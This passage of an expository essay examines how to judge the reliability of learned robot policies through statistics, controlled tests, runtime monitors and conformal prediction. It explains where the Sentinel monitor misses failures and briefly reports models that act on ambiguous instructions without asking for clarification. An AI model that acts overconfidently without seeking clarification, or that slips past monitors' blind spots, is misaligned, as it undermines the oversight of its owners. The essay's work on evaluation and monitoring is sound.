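Suppose a robot fails in 44% of attempts, mishandling the object in 40% and choosing the wrong object in 4%. A new model cuts the handling failures to 4% of attempts, but the robot chooses the wrong object as often as before. The total failure rate falls to 8%, and wrong choices now account for half of all failures, up from one in 11.

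The improvement from π0 to π0.5 also depended on the test. When researchers moved the target in two LIBERO-Goal tasks, π0.5's success rate was 70 percentage points higher than π0's. When they instead asked for a different object in a familiar scene, π0.5 touched the requested object only two percentage points more often. The newer model was much better at finding an object in a new place, but hardly better at switching from the usual object to a different one when asked.

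A lower error rate shows that the robot handles more of the situations in the test, which may be all that matters to an owner whose kitchen resembles them. The rate could have fallen because the network's concept has come closer to the human one, or because the training data now cover more of the cases where the two differ. To separate these explanations, testers have to break the coincidences on purpose, for example by putting the cheese where the sponge usually lies. If the concept has improved, errors should fall about as fast on these tests as in ordinary kitchens, but if only the coverage has improved, they should fall more slowly on the tests.

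The rate also counts every failure equally, whether the robot brings a child a knife or leaves a toy on the floor. And safer robots will probably be given more work, so the number of errors can rise even as the rate falls. If 100 robots each do 20 tasks a day and pick the wrong object once in 1,000 tasks, they make two such errors a day. If the error rate then falls tenfold and the number of robots rises to 10,000, they make 20. Each owner would see an error only about once in 500 days, and by then few owners would still be watching the robot.

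## Judging when a learned system will work

An owner who has stopped watching a robot is relying on its record. That record supports a weaker conclusion than most people would draw, even if every future kitchen resembles the test kitchens.

### What a success rate supports

Suppose a robot has wiped a table correctly 100 times in a row. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time is

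$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ attempts without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, which is known as the rule of three. (The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996.) For 100 wipes without a failure, the bound is 3%. A robot with that failure rate would fail about four times a week at 20 tasks a day. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 takes 3,000 attempts without a failure, or 100 hours of testing at two minutes per attempt.

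Most robot experiments are much smaller. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which ran ten trials per method and task, lists the 95% interval for every possible result. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from 72% to 100%, and five out of ten with 24% to 76%. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, recommends at least 100 attempts at a task before drawing any conclusion about it. Comparing two policies takes more trials, and according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), telling a success rate of 60% from one of 70% requires about 356 independent trials of each policy.

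Published results often lack adequate statistical support. *Physical AI* cites an audit of LIBERO scores in which many claimed improvements were not statistically significant. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) notes that RoboArena, a comparison of policies across seven institutions and thousands of attempts, reports neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy.

### Attempts in the same home

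Figure's test of Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes was large by these standards, with 237 successes in 420 attempts. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of

$$0.564\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.564\times0.436}{420}}=0.564\pm0.047$$

or about 52% to 61%. This calculation treats the 420 attempts as independent, but attempts in the same home share a floor, a bed and the width of the doorways. If the robot can't get round the bed once, it will probably fail the next time too.

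Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two attempts in the same home. It is 0 if the result of one tells us nothing about the other, and 1 if all the attempts in a home succeed or fail together. With $m$ attempts per home, each with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of a home's total is $m\sigma^2$ plus $m(m-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$ each. That is larger than for independent attempts by a factor called the design effect:

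$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

Figure averaged 14 attempts per home. The value of $\rho$ is unknown, but if we assume 0.2, the design effect is 3.6. The 420 attempts then carry as much information as 117 independent ones, and the interval widens by a factor of $\sqrt{3.6}$, to about 47%–65%. If $\rho$ were 1, the effective sample size would be 30, the number of homes, and the interval would be 39%–74%. 腾讯科技 reports that each attempt started from a separate arrangement of objects, which probably reduces $\rho$, but attempts in the same home still shared fixed features such as the width of the doorways.

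Clustering matters even more for the robot that wiped a table 100 times if all the wipes were in one kitchen. With $\rho=0.2$, they provide about as much information about kitchens in general as five wipes in five different kitchens, and five successes in a row can't rule out a failure rate of 45%.

A combined rate also hides differences between tasks. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) acknowledges that pooling results treats different tasks as interchangeable. Helix 2.5 did much better at making beds than at tidying living rooms, so its overall rate of 56% applies only to an owner who wants the three tested chores done equally often.

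### A change of conditions

Every such interval applies only to a particular range of situations. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) makes this explicit by defining a distribution of real environments and assuming that the tested ones are drawn from it at random. The interval is meant to contain the average success rate over that distribution.

Suppose a robot always fails on glossy tabletops and never fails otherwise. Let $f_c$ be its failure rate in condition $c$, $p_c$ the share of tests in that condition and $q_c$ the share of actual use. Then

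$$F_{\text{test}}=\sum_c p_c f_c \qquad\text{and}\qquad F_{\text{use}}=\sum_c q_c f_c$$

If a robot fails on every glossy table and nowhere else, and glossy tables make up 1% of the tests but 20% of use, it fails 1% of the time in testing and 20% of the time in use. A million tests would give a 95% confidence interval of 0.98% to 1.02%, but the failure rate for the robot's owners would still be about 20 times higher.

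Testers who know that gloss matters can correct for it by measuring the failure rate on glossy tables separately and weighting it by how common such tables are. They would have to seek those tables out, since a random sample of 420 attempts would include only about four. If they don't know that gloss matters, all they can give is a worst case. When a share $\delta$ of use falls outside the tested conditions, and the rest resembles the tests, the failure rate in use is at most

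$$(1-\delta)F_{\text{test}}+\delta$$

If a system fails in 1% of tests and a share $\delta$ = 5% of its use falls outside the tested conditions, its overall failure rate is at most about 6%. This bound requires an estimate of $\delta$, but not a list of the untested conditions.

Simulation makes it easier to test many conditions, but only those that somebody built into the simulator. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a method that combines simulated and real trials. This reduces the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter if simulated and real results are closely correlated, but not at all if they are almost unrelated.

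### Changing one thing at a time

A success rate is more informative if testers change only one feature of the scene, since any drop beyond chance must then come from that feature. Target replacement and the matte panels in the mirror experiments are examples. Testers can run each scene with and without the change and compare the pairs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* includes a calculation for comparing two policies, in which detecting a 20-point difference takes 57 matched pairs, though the number depends on how often the two results in a pair differ.

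A task ladder is a series of such tests that removes a regularity step by step. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) built one that gradually removes the link between an object and its place. A simulated arm faced an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker pen, and received instructions such as "grasp the apple". On the lowest step, each object stayed within its own small region, about the size of those in LIBERO. The regions grew on the next two steps, and on the top step any object could be anywhere. Emukpere and colleagues retrained SmolVLA, a small policy, for each step and made 100 test attempts.

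| Where each object could be | Grasped the requested object | Grasped any object | Ended within 5 cm of the requested object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own region, 4 × 6 cm | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Own region, 8 × 12 cm | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| Own region, 12 × 16 cm | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| Anywhere on a 35 × 50 cm surface | 2% | 12% | 4% |

Someone who tested only on the lowest step would have reported 90% and had no reason to expect the results on the higher steps. The rise from 37% to 41% could be due to chance, and the policy also had 1,000 demonstrations on the third step instead of 500. On the top step, increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 made no difference.

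The middle steps show mainly clumsy grasping. If the objects were spread evenly over their 12 × 16 cm regions, an arm that always went to the centre of the right region would end within 5 cm of the object about 41% of the time. SmolVLA's arm ended that close every time, so the policy must have used the camera images to find the object within its region.

Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the failures with several objects come from choosing the target rather than from carrying out the grasp, but this is too strong for the trials with five objects. An arm that went to one of the five at random would have ended near the right one about 20% of the time. SmolVLA did so only 4% of the time, so it often wasn't heading for any object at all. Even with a single object on the table, it failed in 85% of attempts.

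Another test in the same paper is better evidence about object concepts. In training, each object appeared in three of the five small regions, and the test put it in one of the other two, so only the pairing of object and region was new. Success fell from 44% to 0%. The arm ended near the requested object in 2% of attempts, down from 100%. It still grasped something in 31% of attempts, and what it grasped must nearly always have been the wrong object.

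These are simulated results for one skill and, in most cases, one small policy. A much larger policy, π0.5, also did badly on the two hardest steps, scoring 10% and 6%, but the experimenters trained only the part that produces movements, which may have lowered its scores.

Tests that change one thing at a time can miss failures that appear only when two things change. Suppose a robot is meant to pick up a sponge, but its policy picks up anything with at least two of three properties: yellow, soft and left of the sink. If the sponge loses any one of these, the robot still picks it up, so the policy passes all three tests. But the robot doesn't pick up a blue sponge on the right. Such tests also cover only the regularities their designers suspected.

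### Predicting where a model can be trusted

Tests measure how well a policy works overall, but a robot could also judge whether it will work in each situation as it arises. An early way to do this comes from robots that plan with a dynamics model, a program that predicts what will happen if the robot makes a given movement. These models simplify the physics, so their predictions fail in some situations. For example, a model that treats water as moving rigidly with its cup works for carrying the cup slowly and level, but is useless for pouring.

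A model precondition is the set of situations in which the prediction is good enough. If $s$ is the current state, $a$ an action, $\hat{s}'$ the predicted next state and $s'$ the actual one, the precondition is

$$\{(s,a): \|\hat{s}'(s,a)-s'(s,a)\|\le\epsilon\}$$

for some tolerated error $\epsilon$. The robot can't compute this directly, because it doesn't know $s'$ until it has acted. Engineers therefore collect cases in which predictions turned out well or badly and train a second model to estimate the error. The planner then keeps to actions whose estimated error is small. *Planning with learned model preconditions for water manipulation* reports that this works for pouring and carrying water. Newman, in *Helping robots learn what they can and can’t do in new situations*, describes related work at the University of Michigan, aimed at materials such as rope and cloth, in which the robot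 also recovers after finding that its model is unreliable.

An estimator that predicts a learned model's errors from collected cases is the closest thing in robotics to a specification of where an abstraction holds. It assumes that errors in a new situation follow the same pattern as errors in the collected cases. If all of those cases involved water, the estimator may approve a movement that spills syrup, because its inputs don't distinguish the two liquids.

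The method also doesn't carry over easily to a vision-language-action model, which outputs movements without predicting their results. Engineers could instead train an estimator on the policy's past successes and failures. But if the sponge was the only yellow object in every past kitchen, nothing in that data would train the estimator to reject a kitchen with cheese in it. Even a perfect dynamics model wouldn't help here, because it could predict exactly how the cheese will smear without identifying that as a failure.

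### Watching the robot at work

A runtime monitor is a separate check that tracks a policy as it runs and signals likely failure. Agia's dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, presents a monitor called Sentinel, which combines two detectors because failures come in two broad kinds.

The fast detector looks for erratic behaviour. Because a policy replans before it has carried out a whole chunk of movements, consecutive plans overlap. In normal operation the new plan roughly agrees with the old one about the stretch they share. Let $\bar{\pi}_i$ be the distribution of movements for that stretch in plan $i$, and $\tilde{\pi}_{i+1}$ the distribution for the same stretch in the next plan. The detector adds up the differences as the task goes on:

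$$\eta=\sum_i \hat{D}(\bar{\pi}_i,\tilde{\pi}_{i+1})$$

The detector raises an alarm when $\eta$ passes a threshold, which Agia set so that 95% of a set of successful runs stayed below it. Comparing whole distributions matters because a policy may reasonably go round an obstacle on either side, so two single samples could differ widely even when nothing is wrong.

The slow detector is a vision-language model that receives a video of the attempt so far, the time limit and a description of the task, and judges whether the robot is making progress. It is meant to catch robots that stall, drift off or confidently put an object in the wrong place.

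In a simulated box-closing task, the consistency check caught 99% of failures in a set where most were erratic. It caught only 44% of failures of progress, because the policy's plans agreed with one another while the robot did the wrong thing. Adding the vision-language model raised this figure to 93%, but also raised the false alarm rate by seven percentage points. On a real robot pushing a chair under a table, the two detectors together caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successes. Catching ten out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%.

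Sentinel's mathematical guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. If a new successful run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs, the chance of a false alarm from the consistency check is at most the chosen level. How low that level can be depends on the number of calibration runs. With $M$ runs, a new score has a one in $M+1$ chance of being the highest, so the lowest false alarm rate that the ten runs used for the chair could guarantee is one in 11. Agia notes that a guarantee on detecting failures would need failed runs for calibration as well.

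False alarms matter more as robots improve. Suppose a robot fails in 1% of tasks, and its monitor catches 93% of failures but also goes off in 10% of successes. In 1,000 tasks, the monitor will catch about nine failures and raise 99 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 12 will be real.

Agia varied the size and position of objects to create unfamiliar conditions, so these results don't show whether Sentinel would detect a policy picking up the wrong object. The consistency check would probably miss a policy that picks up the cheese instead of the sponge, since a policy that picks up whatever is yellow would plan to do so consistently. The vision-language model might catch the error, but only if its concept of a sponge is sound where the policy's isn't. It would miss an error caused by a cue that misleads both, such as a reflection.

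General models are becoming better at this kind of supervision. Anthropic reports that newer models more often detect when a policy's proposed action will fail and are less likely to accept its proposals indiscriminately. A policy supervised by a general model still does worse than the policy alone, although the best supervisors close most of the gap. On tasks the policy can't do alone, the best supervisors improve results overall. Supervisors can also make results worse by interrupting a robot that was about to succeed.

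### Asking for help

A robot can ask a person for help before it acts, but it has to decide when to ask, because a robot that always asks is of little use. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) proposed an influential way to decide. It uses conformal prediction, a method that turns a model's unreliable confidence into a set of answers with a guaranteed error rate.

A language model lists possible next steps and gives each a probability $\hat{p}$. Engineers first collect $N$ calibration scenarios with known right answers and score each by $1-\hat{p}(\text{right answer})$, so a high score means that the model gave the right answer little credit. To allow an error rate of $\epsilon$, they take $\hat{q}$, the score at position $\lceil(N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$ when the scores run from lowest to highest. In a new scene $x$, the robot keeps every option $y$ in the set

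$$C(x)=\{y:\hat{p}(y\mid x)\ge 1-\hat{q}\}$$

If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks.

For example, with 99 scenarios and an allowed error rate of 10%, $\hat{q}$ is the 90th-lowest score. If the new scenario is of the same kind as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no higher than $\hat{q}$, in which case the set contains the right answer. If $\hat{q}$ is 0.7, the set keeps every option with a probability of at least 30%. A robot that gives the sponge 50% and a cloth 40% will therefore keep both and ask which one to use.

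The proof doesn't depend on how good the model is. A bad model just produces larger sets and more questions. But the proof does require the new scene and the calibration scenes to be exchangeable, meaning that they could have come in any order. A kitchen with a yellow packet of cheese breaks this condition if no calibration kitchen had one. The model may give the cheese 90%, and the robot then picks it up without asking. The guarantee is also an average, so a robot that is always right in nine kitchens out of ten and always wrong in the tenth could still meet it.

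Later work has applied conformal prediction to other problems, including setting Sentinel's threshold. More capable models still need it, since those tested in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* often acted on ambiguous instructions without asking for clarification. Conformal prediction could correct for this overconfidence, but only in the kinds of scene used for calibration.

### Where robots are already reliable

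Some learned systems work well enough to sell. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, reviews what robots could do in industry, homes and navigation as of February 2026.

| Task | Reported reliability | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Picking and moving goods in warehouses | Over 99%, possibly 99.9% | Space designed around the robot |
| Folding towels for commercial laundries | 99% passed quality checks | Simple, uniform items |
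| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | 95% | One-hour demonstration in one setting |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 95% | Varied garments |
| Folding jeans and similar items | 75% | Varied garments |
| A set of precise skills, such as turning a key | About 52% | Training for each specific task |

The figures aren't directly comparable, because the one for warehouses comes from interviews with roboticists and several others come from the companies themselves. Still, the pattern is fairly clear, and Rivière and Denain summarize it as autonomy working where the environment is controlled or forgiving. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that handles everything from books to bags of sweets, works in an area without people and calls a person in the rare cases it can't manage. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads boxes from containers, but an employee has to bring it to the right container.

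Restricting the environment therefore explains part of this success, because it keeps actual use close to the tested conditions, which makes $\delta$ small and the measured success rate relevant. But it doesn't ensure that the success rate is high. The robot that turned a key seems to have trained on those particular locks, and the set of skills that includes key turning still averaged only 52%. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Helix 2.5, in its 30 unfamiliar homes, only matched the success rate of its predecessor at a single site where Figure had collected training data. The older model presumably failed in a large share of attempts even at that site.

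Restricting the environment is not always necessary. Underwater robots inspect pipes and cables in open water, and Rivière and Denain infer from years of commercial use that they succeed well over 99% of the time. Inspection tolerates position errors that grasping does not, since a robot that drifts 10 cm off course can still film a pipe, but a gripper that is off by 10 cm will miss a glass.

Some robots may also work well because their jobs don't require them to pick out the right object. A robot folding towels for a laundry never has to tell a towel from something else, because everything in front of it is a towel. Stretch has to move every box in the container, so it can't choose the wrong one. A policy can be over 99% reliable in such jobs with a very poor concept of the object, so its record there isn't evidence that it could find a towel in a bedroom.

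Engineers can restrict a system more reliably by listing permitted conditions ("only these 20 objects on the counter") than by listing forbidden ones ("no mirrors, no wet floors"), because a list of forbidden conditions omits whatever nobody foresaw. A list of permitted objects would exclude the cheese even if nobody had thought of it. Warehouses can enforce such a list, but households mostly can't, and as Rivière and Denain point out, nobody would want to retrain a robot after buying new pans.

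### What a buyer or regulator could ask to see

In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Ando proposes that papers about robots include a "deployment-evidence card". It would list the robot, the site, the number of trials, the number and type of human interventions, the safety monitor, the fallback when something goes wrong and any conditions known to be excluded from the robot's use. Developers could write "not measured" for any item, which is sensible because an admitted gap is more useful to a buyer than an omitted item. The card is still only a proposal, and Ando accepts that someone has to check whether the evidence on it predicts fewer failures later.

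For a robot that has to tell objects apart, the statistics and experiments above suggest asking for more specific things:

- Successes and attempts for each task and each site, with intervals that allow for repeated attempts in the same place. A person stepping in should count as a failure.
- A description of how the developer chose the test conditions, and an estimate of how much real use falls outside them.
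- Tests that put a familiar object in a new place and a different object in the familiar place, with a record of which object the robot touched. Ideally, someone other than the developer would choose the scenes and keep them private, so that nobody can train for them.
- For any monitor, the share of failures it missed as well as its false alarms, and where the calibration runs came from.
- A list of permitted conditions, and evidence of what the robot does when it meets something else.

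Requirements should be stricter when a system's errors could do more harm, so a regulator would want dangerous errors counted separately. Ando suggests making safety a condition the system must meet, so that a high score for competence can't make up for missing evidence about safety.

By the rule of three, a system has to complete about 30,000 tasks without a dangerous error to show that such errors happen less than once in 10,000 tasks. No laboratory is likely to run that many by hand, but 100 robots doing 20 tasks a day would complete them in 15 days. A regulator could therefore allow a small, supervised release and make a larger one depend on its record. Supervision is essential because the count is valid only if someone notices the errors. An update to the network can also change which cues it relies on, so the count has to start again for each new version.
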